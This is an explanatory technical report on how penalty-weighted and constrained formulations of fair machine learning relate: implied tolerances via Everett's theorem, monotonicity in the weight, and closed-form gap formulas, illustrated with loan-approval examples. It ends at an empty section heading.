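# Fairness penalties and fairness constraints: which tolerance a penalty weight implies, and when the two problems have the same solution

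## What are the constrained and penalized forms of a fair learning problem?

Fair machine learning deals with models whose decisions fall unevenly on groups of people. For example, a bank's model may approve loans for a larger share of men than of women because the past records it was trained on show the same pattern. One remedy is to include fairness in training, which has two standard forms. In the constrained form, training minimizes error while keeping the difference between the groups within a stated limit. In the penalized form, training minimizes error plus a fixed weight times the difference, with no limit on the difference. According to *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), people who train deep networks often use the penalized form even when they are given a limit, so it matters how the two forms are related.

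### The fairness gap

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written $w$. A loan model, for example, takes an applicant's data, such as income, and returns a decision or a score that a threshold turns into a decision. Training adjusts $w$ to make the training loss $L(w)$ small. The loss is usually the average distance, over past cases, between the model's output and the right answer. It is close to the error rate, but the logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no questions, also grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

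Each applicant also belongs to one of two groups, A and B. Suppose the model accepts 60% of the applicants in A and 40% of those in B. The fairness gap is then $|0.60 - 0.40| = 0.20$. Demographic parity is the standard under which this gap should be zero:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid A) = P(\text{accept} \mid B).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different standard, equal opportunity, which compares only the people who merit the good outcome. For loans, those are the applicants who would repay:

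$$P(\text{accept} \mid A, \text{repays}) = P(\text{accept} \mid B, \text{repays}).$$

The two measures can give very different results for the same decisions. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group A, 50 would repay, and the model accepts 45 of them plus 15 who would default. In group B, 40 would repay, and the model accepts 34 of them plus 6 who would default. The acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 0.20. Among applicants who would repay, the rates are 90% and 85%, so the gap under equal opportunity is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.10, the model satisfies equal opportunity but not the limit on the gap in acceptance rates.

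Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model. In the example, a model that accepted exactly the people who repay would accept 50% of A and 40% of B, which is a gap of 0.10 under demographic parity and zero under equal opportunity. Either measure can be used in the same place in the optimization problem, so the choice between them is not a mathematical one.

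In this report, a fairness gap is always the difference between the two rates, though some authors use their ratio instead. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, treat both, as the "mean difference" and the "disparate impact factor". The ratio in the example is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, which fails the 80% rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports.

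### Two ways to write the problem

Let $C(w)$ be the fairness gap of the model with parameters $w$. The constrained problem is

$$\min_w \; L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(w) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest gap that the problem allows. The weighted-sum penalized problem has no $\varepsilon$ in it. It adds the gap to the loss, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

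$$\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda\, C(w).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and the gap of the resulting model is the base gap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | the model's parameters | training | none of interest |
| $L(w)$ | training loss | the data and the chosen loss function | depends on the loss function |
| $C(w)$ | fairness gap | the model's decisions on the two groups | difference in rates, 0 to 1 |
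| $\varepsilon$ | tolerance | whoever states the requirement | same as the gap |
| $\lambda$ | penalty weight | whoever trains the model | loss per unit of gap |

The last two rows matter most. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points. A regulator or a bank's compliance office can choose it without seeing the loss function, and anyone with the list of decisions can check it. A weight converts the gap into units of loss. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 0.20 adds 0.10 to the loss, and whether 0.10 is a lot depends on how large the loss is. In this sense, as Ramirez and colleagues put it, a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". If an engineer switches from averaging the loss over 10,000 records to summing it, the loss becomes 10,000 times larger, and the weight has to go from 0.5 to 5,000 to keep the same effect, although nobody's view of fairness has changed.

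The constrained problem can also exclude a model that the penalized problem allows. Suppose there are only two models, one with loss 0.40 and gap 0.20, the other with loss 0.45 and gap 0.05. A tolerance of 0.10 excludes the first model, however accurate it is. With a penalty, either model can be chosen, depending on the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 0.50 and 0.475, so the second model is chosen. At $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 0.44 and 0.46, so the first is chosen.

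There is a third formula, which also goes by the name of penalty. A violation penalty charges only for the part of the gap above a stated tolerance:

$$\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; C(w) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, a penalty on violations is zero for a model with a gap of 0.08. The weighted sum would add a penalty of $0.08\lambda$, and shrinking the gap would keep lowering that penalty until the gap reached zero. Both forms are called penalties, which causes some confusion. Ramirez and colleagues criticize weighted sums but explicitly exempt penalties on violations. *An Analysis of Regularized Approaches for Constrained Machine Learning* (Lombardi, Baldo and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula $L + \lambda C$, where $C$ is an index of violation, so it looks just like the weighted sum. Readers can tell the two forms apart by checking whether $C$ includes a tolerance.

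### Convexity, the trade-off curve and the Lagrange multiplier

How closely the two forms match depends heavily on whether their functions are convex. A function is convex if, as with a bowl, the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. On a convex function, every local minimum (a point with no lower point nearby) is also a global minimum (a point with no lower point anywhere), so a procedure that goes downhill until it can go no further has found the best value. A constrained problem is convex only if, in addition, any blend of two permitted models is also permitted. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many local minima, and training may well stop at one that is not global. Acceptance rates are hard to optimize even for simple models, because each decision flips abruptly when a score crosses the threshold. Researchers therefore often train on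 a smoother substitute called a surrogate.

The trade-off curve plots the lowest loss achievable in the constrained problem against the tolerance. The loss is highest when the tolerance is zero, and it never rises as the tolerance grows, because a larger tolerance only adds models to choose from. Once the tolerance reaches the base gap, the curve is flat, because ordinary training already meets the constraint and a larger tolerance can't reduce the loss further.

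In between, the typical curve drops steeply at first and then levels off. In a simulated example from *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), the models predict a number, and the gap is measured between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. A tolerance that removed almost half of the original gap raised the squared error about a quarter as much as a tolerance of zero did, which is roughly what a parabola would give. This shape is common but not guaranteed, and the exceptions cause problems for penalties.

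The Lagrange multiplier connects this picture to the penalty weight. The classical way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective, which gives

$$L(w) + \lambda\,\bigl(C(w) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this differs from the weighted sum only by the constant $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the same $w$ minimizes both. The Lagrange multiplier is the weight associated with the constraint at its optimum. Where the trade-off curve is smooth, the multiplier equals the curve's steepness, which is how much the best loss falls per unit of extra tolerance. If raising the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the best loss from 0.420 to 0.418, the multiplier there is about 0.2. The multiplier is zero when the tolerance exceeds the base gap.

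Solving the constrained problem for a chosen tolerance yields a multiplier, while solving the penalized problem for a chosen weight yields a fairness gap. In experiments with real data in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), raising the weight $\lambda$ reduced the classifiers' fairness gap and increased their error rate.

Requiring an absolute gap of at most $\varepsilon$ imposes two constraints, one for each direction of the difference, and each has its own multiplier. Menon and Williamson subtract one multiplier from the other to get a single $\lambda$, which can therefore be negative.

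### Where the two forms came from

Fair learning was first described in terms of constraints. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, which is demographic parity with a tolerance of zero. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues minimized expected loss subject to a fairness constraint and showed that a linear program can solve the problem. Their constraint applied to individuals, requiring that any two people who are similar for the task have similar chances of each outcome.

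*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) introduced the best-known early penalty, the prejudice remover. It adds a term with weight $\eta$ to the loss of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions. (The paper uses $\lambda$ for the weight of a separate, ordinary penalty against overfitting.) The term measures the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive feature, meaning how much a decision reveals about the person's group, and is zero when the two are independent. Mutual information is on a different scale from the gap: for two groups of equal size with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.20 and the mutual information is about 0.02. A weight of 5 would add 1.0 to the loss if the penalty were the gap, and about 0.1 if it were the mutual information.

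Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 census records, predicting whether a person's income was high, with gender as the sensitive feature. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes.

| Weight $\eta$ | Accuracy | Fairness gap of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| no fairness term | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |

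The values in the right-hand column could not have been determined from those in the left-hand column before training. The last row is also somewhat suspect, because the model at $\eta = 30$ was barely better than one that answers "low" for everyone. Women made up about a third of the records, so roughly 76% of all the people had low incomes, and answering "low" for everyone would have been right about 76% of the time with a gap of exactly zero. On synthetic data the results became unstable above $\eta = 200$, which Kamishima and colleagues attribute to the many local minima of their objective.

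Zafar, Valera and colleagues set a bound instead in *Fairness Constraints* (2015; conference version 2017). They minimized the loss while keeping the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary between $-c$ and $c$. For a binary attribute with groups of equal size, that covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' average distances. The bound keeps the problem convex for models such as logistic regression. It states a tolerance on distances rather than on acceptance rates, and Zafar and colleagues could link the two only by experiment. The companion paper, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), included an explicit $\varepsilon$ in a constraint on the groups' error rates.

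Zafar and colleagues also posed the reverse problem, minimizing the covariance while keeping the loss within a factor $1 + \gamma$ of its unconstrained minimum. They intended this version for employers who can justify some disparity by business necessity. It sets a tolerance for accuracy and accepts whatever gap remains. They remarked in passing that one could move their fairness constraints into the objective, with the Lagrange multipliers as penalty weights, so the connection between the two forms appeared early in the literature.

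Both forms are still in use. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compares algorithms that keep differences in loss between groups within a stated bound. One of the comparison methods in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) penalizes the squared difference between the groups' average scores. AIF360, a software toolkit for fair machine learning, includes the prejudice remover with a default weight of 1.0. The documentation describes this weight only as a "fairness penalty parameter" and gives no corresponding gap between groups.

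A bank that sets $\lambda = 0.5$ for its own loan model is in the same position as a user who accepts that default. It knows how much each point of gap adds to the loss, but it has not set a maximum gap. What can the bank promise a regulator about the trained model's gap?

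## Which constrained problem does a penalized model solve?

The bank can't guarantee anything about the gap before training, but it can measure the gap afterward. Suppose the gap is 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.5$. If training found the true minimum of $L + 0.5\,C$, then no available model with a gap of 0.05 or less has a lower training loss. Although the bank didn't choose 0.05, it has then solved the constrained problem with that tolerance, which is called the implied tolerance.

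### Everett's theorem

The result comes from military operations research. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) addresses the problem of maximizing a payoff while keeping the use of several resources within limits. In the fairness problem, the loss (with the sign reversed) replaces the payoff, and the gap replaces the resource.

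**Theorem.** Let $\lambda \ge 0$, and let $w^*$ be a global minimizer of $L + \lambda C$. Then $w^*$ minimizes $L$ among all models $w$ with $C(w) \le C(w^*)$.

**Proof.** Take any $w$ with $C(w) \le C(w^*)$.

1. Since $w^*$ is a minimizer, $L(w^*) + \lambda C(w^*) \le L(w) + \lambda C(w)$.
2. Rearranging, $L(w^*) \le L(w) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(w^*) - C(w)\bigr)$.
3. Neither $\lambda$ nor the bracket is negative, so $L(w^*) \le L(w)$.

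The proof requires only a nonnegative weight and a model that is the global minimizer. It doesn't assume convexity, differentiability or continuity. Everett stressed that the objective can be arbitrary and the set of options can be "any set whatever". So the theorem covers neural networks, decision trees and raw acceptance rates, even where these are discontinuous.

It also covers a list of four models. In the table below, models 1 and 4 are the pair from the earlier comparison of constraints and penalties, with two more between them. The last three columns give $L + \lambda C$, with the lowest total in bold.

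| Model | Loss | Gap | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.3$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.420** | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.425 | **0.455** | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.455 | 0.465 | **0.475** |

At $\lambda = 0.3$, model 2 solves the penalized problem, with a gap of 0.15. Models 3 and 4 also have gaps of at most 0.15, but their losses are higher, as the theorem requires.

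Step 2 of the proof is stronger than the theorem because it holds for every $w$, including models with a larger gap. Moving from $w^*$ to a model with a smaller gap raises the loss by at least $\lambda$ times the reduction in the gap, and moving to one with a larger gap lowers the loss by at most $\lambda$ times the increase. Going from model 2 to model 4 shrinks the gap by 0.10, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ the loss must rise by at least 0.03, and it rises by 0.04. So with a positive weight, no model with a smaller gap can match the loss of $w^*$.

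The implied tolerance is always on the function that the penalty contains. Penalizing the squared gap still implies a tolerance on the gap itself, since $C(w)^2 \le C(w^*)^2$ means the same as $C(w) \le C(w^*)$. The prejudice remover penalizes mutual information, so its solution has the lowest loss among models with no more mutual information than its own. Those models may include some with larger gaps than the solution's and exclude some with smaller gaps. The theorem also applies to a violation penalty. If the stated tolerance is 0.10 and the penalized model has a gap of 0.13, it solves the constrained problem for a tolerance of 0.13.

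### The theorem in machine learning

Lombardi and colleagues restated the result for machine learning as their Theorem 1, with a vector of constraints instead of one. Under this theorem, an optimal solution of the penalized problem is also optimal for a constrained problem whose thresholds are the constraint values that the solution attains. They saw this as a real argument for penalties, but added that the threshold "cannot be a priori chosen". Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties for this, calling the level that the model reaches "a byproduct of the chosen coefficient".

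Theorem 1 also has a version for local minima, which matters more for neural networks. If $w^*$ is only a local minimizer of the penalized total, the same three steps apply to nearby models, so $w^*$ is also a local minimizer of the constrained problem with tolerance $C(w^*)$. This is a much weaker guarantee. A bank that trains a network to a local minimum with a gap of 0.15 knows that small changes to the parameters won't lower the loss without enlarging the gap, but a network with very different parameters could still have a lower loss and a smaller gap.

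### When training stops short of the minimum

Numerical training never lands exactly on a minimum, so the theorem would be of little use if it broke down at the first rounding error. It doesn't. Suppose training returns a model $\hat w$ whose penalized total is within $\delta$ of the minimum. Then for any $w$ with $C(w) \le C(\hat w)$,

$$L(\hat w) \;\le\; L(w) + \lambda\,\bigl(C(w) - C(\hat w)\bigr) + \delta \;\le\; L(w) + \delta.$$

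A model whose penalized objective is within $\delta$ of the minimum has a loss within $\delta$ of the best loss at its own gap, whatever the penalty weight. Lu, Monteiro and Yuan (2009) prove this for any finite number of constraints in *Convex Optimization Methods for Dimension Reduction and Coefficient Estimation* and call it the "approximate Everett's theorem".

No such guarantee holds for the gap, which can change a lot when training misses the minimum slightly. At $\lambda = 0.3$, model 4 has a total of 0.465, only 0.01 above the minimum. If training returned model 4 instead of model 2, the implied tolerance would be 0.05 instead of 0.15. The bank would still have a model with the lowest loss for its gap, but that model would solve a different constrained problem.

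To use the guarantee, one also has to know $\delta$. For convex problems, solvers can routinely calculate an upper bound on it as they run. Lu, Monteiro and Yuan ran their solvers on a penalized regression problem until that bound fell below $10^{-8}$. For a neural network, the penalized minimum is unknown, so one can't tell how far above it training has stopped.

### What happens when the weight goes up

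People who raise a penalty weight expect the gap to shrink. For global minimizers they are right, or at least the gap cannot grow. Let $w_1$ be a minimizer at weight $\lambda_1$ and $w_2$ a minimizer at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$L(w_1) + \lambda_1 C(w_1) \le L(w_2) + \lambda_1 C(w_2),$$
$$L(w_2) + \lambda_2 C(w_2) \le L(w_1) + \lambda_2 C(w_1).$$

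Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\bigl(C(w_2) - C(w_1)\bigr) \le 0.$$

The first factor is positive, so $C(w_2) \le C(w_1)$. Substituting this into the first line gives $L(w_1) \le L(w_2)$, so the loss never falls as the weight rises. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, prove the result about the gap for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary set, also without assuming convexity. The result also justifies the usual way of choosing a weight, as in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), where a grid search picks the smallest weight that brings the gap below 0.01.

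With several penalties, the result holds for one weight at a time. If the other weights stay fixed, their terms can count as part of $L$, and the proof goes through for the remaining gap. Lombardi and colleagues state the monotonicity without a proof and without this condition, and the condition is necessary. Consider a choice between two models, with penalties on both the gap in acceptance rates and the gap among applicants who would repay:

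| | Loss | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap among those who would repay | Total, both weights 0.1 | Total, both weights 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.430** | 0.460 |
| Model Y | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.437 | **0.454** |

Doubling both weights switches the solution from X to Y and raises the gap in acceptance rates from 0.10 to 0.12. The sum of the two gaps can't rise, however, because both weights went up by the same amount.

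Ties are a lesser problem. In the list of four models, models 1 and 2 both have a total of 0.44 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Training could return either, so this weight could imply a tolerance of 0.20 or 0.15. Every minimizer at a larger weight still has a gap no greater than that of any minimizer at 0.2. Fornasier and colleagues show that there are at most countably many such weights, because the gap jumps downward at each of them and a function that never rises can have at most countably many jumps. The list has two, at 0.2 and 0.4. They also show that at every other weight, provided the penalized total is bounded below, the gap converges to a single value as training approaches the minimum.

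This is less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because a weight need only be near a tie to cause trouble. At $\lambda = 0.19$, models 1 and 2 have totals of 0.4380 and 0.4385, and training with an error of 0.001 could return either one. The adding argument still gives a usable bound here. If the two runs stop within $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ of their minima, then

$$C(w_2) \;\le\; C(w_1) + \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

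If each run has an error of 0.001, moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 can raise the gap by at most 0.01. Moving it from 0.30 to 0.31 could raise the gap by as much as 0.20, so comparing runs at nearly equal weights reveals very little.

Local minima are a more serious problem because the proof compares $w_1$ directly with $w_2$, and a local minimizer may have a higher penalized objective than a distant model. Suppose the four models are local minima in separate regions of a network's parameter space. A run at $\lambda = 0.3$ might stop at model 4, and a run at $\lambda = 0.5$ from a different random start might stop at model 2. The gap would then rise from 0.05 to 0.15 even though the weight increased. If both runs stay in one region, and at each run's weight its result has a penalized objective at least as low as the other result's, the two inequalities and the conclusion still hold.

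In experiments, larger weights mostly reduce the gap, as expected. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, found that they tended to do so in most of the methods. The exception was adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second network that tries to guess each person's group, and which was hard to control. In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), the penalty applied to a transformer's attention matrices, which determine how strongly the parts of the input influence one another. As the weight rose, the differences between groups in how well the model ranked cases shrank fairly steadily, while the difference in F1 score, a measure of the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, varied much more. Both results are consistent with the proof, which covers only the function in the penalty. Neither difference was that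 function, so the proof did not guarantee that either would shrink.

### A lower bound for every tolerance

A penalized run also gives information about tolerances other than its own. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the minimum of $L + \lambda C$, and take any tolerance $\varepsilon$. For every model $w$ with $C(w) \le \varepsilon$,

$$L(w) \;\ge\; L(w) + \lambda\,\bigl(C(w) - \varepsilon\bigr) \;\ge\; V(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon.$$

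The first inequality holds because the bracket is zero or negative, and the second holds because $V(\lambda)$ is the minimum. So no model that meets the tolerance can have a loss below $V(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon$. This holds even when the problem is not convex, as *A.6 Lagrange Duality* emphasizes. The loss of any model that meets the tolerance is an upper bound on the best achievable loss, so the two bounds together give an interval that contains it.

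For example, suppose a regulator asks for a tolerance of 0.10 after the bank has solved the penalized problem at $\lambda = 0.3$ and found a minimum of 0.455. Every permitted model then has a loss of at least $0.455 - 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.425$. The bank also has model 4, which could have come from any method and has a gap of 0.05 and a loss of 0.45. The bank can deploy model 4 without solving the constrained problem, knowing that the best permitted model's loss is at most 0.025 lower.

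Different weights give different bounds, and the largest one is the most informative. For the four models, two weights are enough to get the best bound at each of these tolerances:

| Tolerance | Bound from $\lambda = 0.2$ | Bound from $\lambda = 0.4$ | Lowest loss actually achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

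The run at $\lambda = 0.4$ lets the bank narrow its claim about model 4 from 0.025 to 0.02. The true figure is 0.01, since model 3 meets the tolerance with a loss of 0.44.

The certificate is guaranteed to hold only if training finds the true minimum. A run at $\lambda = 0.3$ might stop at model 3, with a total of 0.47, and the bank might take that for the minimum. It would then calculate a lower bound of 0.425 on the loss for a tolerance of 0.15. That bound is false, because model 2 meets the tolerance with a loss of 0.41. Subtracting a known upper limit on the training error $\delta$ from the bound makes it valid. Because the method needs such a limit, it is practical for convex models such as logistic regression with a convex fairness term, but mostly unavailable for deep networks.

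### Tolerances without a weight

The theorem gives a tolerance for every weight, but some tolerances have no corresponding weight. In the last table, model 3 is the best model at a tolerance of 0.10, yet no weight selects it. Model 2 has a lower total than model 3 when $\lambda$ is below 0.4, model 4 does when $\lambda$ is above 0.4, and both do when $\lambda$ is exactly 0.4.

Everett acknowledged that his method might find no solution for given limits, but he called it "fail-safe", by which he meant that any solution it did find was a true one. Charnes and Cooper (1965), in *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected to the word. In simple problems where only the objective was non-convex, they could solve the penalized problem at every weight and still see no way to combine the answers into a reasonable approximation of the constrained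 solution. Both claims are correct, because a method can miss some constrained solutions even if every solution it finds is a true one. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, accepted the theorem and wrote that for many practical problems the required multipliers do not exist, although some weight may give a solution close enough to the stated limits to be useful. For the bank, that solution would be model 4, which has half the gap that the regulator allows and a loss 0.01 higher than necessary.

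## How large is the tolerance that a given weight implies?

The bank usually has to train its model to learn the tolerance that a weight implies. But in a few simple cases, a formula gives the gap for any weight and shows what else the gap depends on. The simplest case has two groups and a squared error.

### The trade-off curve for two groups

Suppose the bank's model predicts each applicant's probability of repaying. Half the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. The average prediction is 0.70 in group A and 0.50 in group B, so the base gap $g$ is 0.20. Suppose also that no other model has a lower squared error, so the bank's model has errors that average zero within each group.

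The cheapest way to shrink the gap is to lower every prediction in A by the same amount $a$ and raise every prediction in B by the same amount $b$. Because the errors average zero, lowering A's predictions by $a$ adds exactly $a^2$ to that group's average squared error. Uneven changes with the same average would add more. If a share $p$ of the applicants is in A and a share $q = 1 - p$ is in B, the total increase is

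$$p\,a^2 + q\,b^2, \quad \text{where } a + b = g - e$$

and $e$ is the gap that remains. The cheapest split is $a = q\,(g-e)$ and $b = p\,(g-e)$, so the smaller group moves further. Substituting these values gives $pq\,(g-e)^2$. With $k = pq$, the trade-off curve is therefore

$$L(e) = L_0 + k\,(g - e)^2,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the original model. For equal groups, $k$ is 0.25. To reach a gap of 0.05, for example, the bank moves the two averages to 0.625 and 0.575. Every prediction moves by 0.075, which adds $0.075^2 \approx 0.0056$ to the loss, the same as $0.25 \times 0.15^2$.

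### A penalty on the gap

A linear penalty adds $\lambda e$. Training then minimizes

$$k\,(g-e)^2 + \lambda e.$$

The derivative with respect to $e$ is $-2k(g-e) + \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives

$$e = g - \frac{\lambda}{2k},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For equal groups this is simply $g - 2\lambda$, so a weight of 0.075 reduces the gap by 0.15, whatever the gap was to begin with. A base gap of 0.20 becomes 0.05, and a base gap of 0.40 becomes 0.25. A base gap of 0.10 disappears.

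The reduction is fixed because removing each further point of gap raises the loss more than removing the one before. Once the bank has removed an amount $r$, removing slightly more raises the loss by $2kr$ per unit, while the penalty always falls by $\lambda$ per unit. These rates are equal at $r = \lambda/(2k)$. There, $\lambda$ is also the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint that the penalized model satisfies.

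### A penalty on the squared gap

Many penalties square the difference between the groups, partly because a square has no kink at zero and is easier to optimize. Training then minimizes

$$k\,(g-e)^2 + \mu e^2,$$

with $\mu$ for the weight. The derivative is $-2k(g-e) + 2\mu e$, and setting it to zero gives

$$e = \frac{k}{k+\mu}\,g.$$

This time the weight determines what fraction of the base gap remains. With $\mu = 0.75$ and equal groups, that fraction is a quarter. No finite weight brings the gap to zero, because as $e$ approaches zero, the penalty falls by only $2\mu e$ per unit of gap removed, which also approaches zero, while the loss rises by close to $2kg$ per unit.

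| Base gap | Gap left by the linear penalty, $\lambda = 0.075$ | Added squared error | Gap left by the squared penalty, $\mu = 0.75$ | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.0014 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0056 | 0.10 | 0.0225 |

The two weights give the same gap only in the middle row. If the bank keeps a weight that gave a gap of 0.05 this year, and next year's data have a base gap of 0.40, the new model will have a gap of 0.25 with $\lambda$ or 0.10 with $\mu$. To get back to 0.05, the bank would have to raise $\lambda$ to 0.175 or $\mu$ to 1.75.

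The penalties also differ in their effect on accuracy. The linear penalty adds at most $\lambda^2/(4k)$ (0.0056 here) to the squared error, however unequal the data are. With the squared penalty, the added error grows with the square of the base gap. A bank that mainly wants its loss of accuracy to be predictable might therefore prefer the linear penalty, but this would leave the largest gaps on the most unequal data.

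### Rescaling and group sizes

The implied tolerance depends on the scale of the loss as well as on the base gap. Some software minimizes half the squared error, which halves $k$ to 0.125. The linear penalty with $\lambda = 0.075$ then reduces the gap by 0.30 instead of 0.15, so a base gap of 0.20 falls to zero. The squared penalty with $\mu = 0.75$ leaves a seventh of the gap instead of a quarter.

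A change of units changes the result only under the linear penalty. Suppose the bank expresses the same predictions as percentages from 0 to 100. The gap becomes 100 times larger and the squared error 10,000 times larger. The linear penalty still reduces the gap by 0.15, which is now 0.15 of a percentage point, so a gap of 20 points falls only to 19.85. The squared penalty grows by the same factor as the squared error, so it still leaves a quarter of the gap.

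The effect of both penalties depends on group sizes. If one group makes up 10% of the applicants, $k$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The linear penalty can then remove a gap of up to 0.42, and the squared penalty leaves 11% of the gap. A given weight reduces the gap more when one group is small, because most of the adjustment falls on few people and adds little to the average error.

### From averages to whole distributions

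Equal average predictions are a weak form of demographic parity, because two groups can have the same average while one has far more very high and very low predictions. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) penalize the distance between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. They solve the penalized problem in closed form for two such distances.

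One is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the average squared difference within pairs of people matched by rank. For example, the person at the 90th percentile of group A is paired with the person at the 90th percentile of group B. If the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift of $g$, the squared distance equals $g^2$.

If the model may use group membership as an input, the formula for averages also holds at each rank under this penalty. The model keeps a fraction $k/(k+\mu)$ of the difference within every pair, where $k$ is again the product of the group shares. In the law school data that Generali Lince and colleagues use, 84.6% of the students are white, so $k$ is about 0.13. A weight of 0.75 would leave 15% of each difference there, compared with 25% for equal groups.

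Employers and lenders often can't use group membership when they make a decision. For such cases, Generali Lince and colleagues pair people whose other features point to opposite groups. The share of each difference that remains then depends on how strongly those features indicate the group. With two equal groups, and features that indicate each person's group with a probability of 75%, the share is $1/(1+2\mu)$, compared with $1/(1+4\mu)$ if the model had the group as an input. At a weight of 0.75, that is 40% instead of 25%. Removing group membership from the model's inputs therefore raises the implied tolerance, even though the weight, the loss and the penalty are the same.

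### A constraint stated as a share of the base unfairness

Since the weight of a squared penalty fixes a ratio, it has a natural counterpart in a constraint that also states a ratio. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, studied that constraint. They measure unfairness $\mathcal U$ by the weighted average squared Wasserstein distance from each group's predictions to a common compromise distribution. For two groups weighted by size, this is $k$ times the squared distance between them. Their constraint is

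$$\mathcal U(f) \le \alpha\,\mathcal U(f^*),$$

where $f^*$ is the best predictor with no fairness requirement and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1.

They proved that the best predictor under this constraint is a blend of two others:

$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\,f^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,f_0,$$

where $f_0$ is the best predictor that satisfies demographic parity exactly. The added squared error is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,\mathcal U(f^*)$. In the example with averages, $\mathcal U(f^*)$ is $kg^2$ and the remaining gap is $\sqrt\alpha\,g$, so this is the same curve, $k(g-e)^2$.

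$\mathcal U$ is in squared units, so halving it leaves 71% of the gap. This is why the added error at $\alpha = 1/2$ is only about 8.6% of what full parity would add. Halving the gap itself requires $\alpha = 1/4$, which raises the added error to 25% of what full parity would add.

The squared penalty and this constraint have the same solution when $\sqrt\alpha = k/(k+\mu)$, or

$$\mu = k\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha} - 1\right).$$

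For equal groups and $\alpha = 0.0625$, this gives $\mu = 0.75$, the weight that leaves a quarter of the gap. If the penalty is $\mathcal U$ itself, with weight $\nu$, the share of the gap that remains is $1/(1+\nu)$, whatever the group sizes. So here, unusually, one can choose the weight before training and know which constraint the solution will satisfy. This works only because the constraint is relative. To guarantee an absolute gap of 0.05, the bank would still need to know the base gap.

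Chzhen and Schreuder consider the relative form an advantage because, in their view, $\alpha$ has a clear practical meaning, while an absolute threshold on other common distances between distributions is hard to interpret. This is a fair point about such distances, but less so about a gap between two acceptance rates or averages, which is easy to interpret. A relative limit also allows a larger gap where the data are more unequal. With a limit of one quarter, a bank with a base gap of 0.40 may keep a gap of 0.10, while one with a base gap of 0.20 may keep only 0.05.

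### When the penalty equalizes some pairs and ignores others

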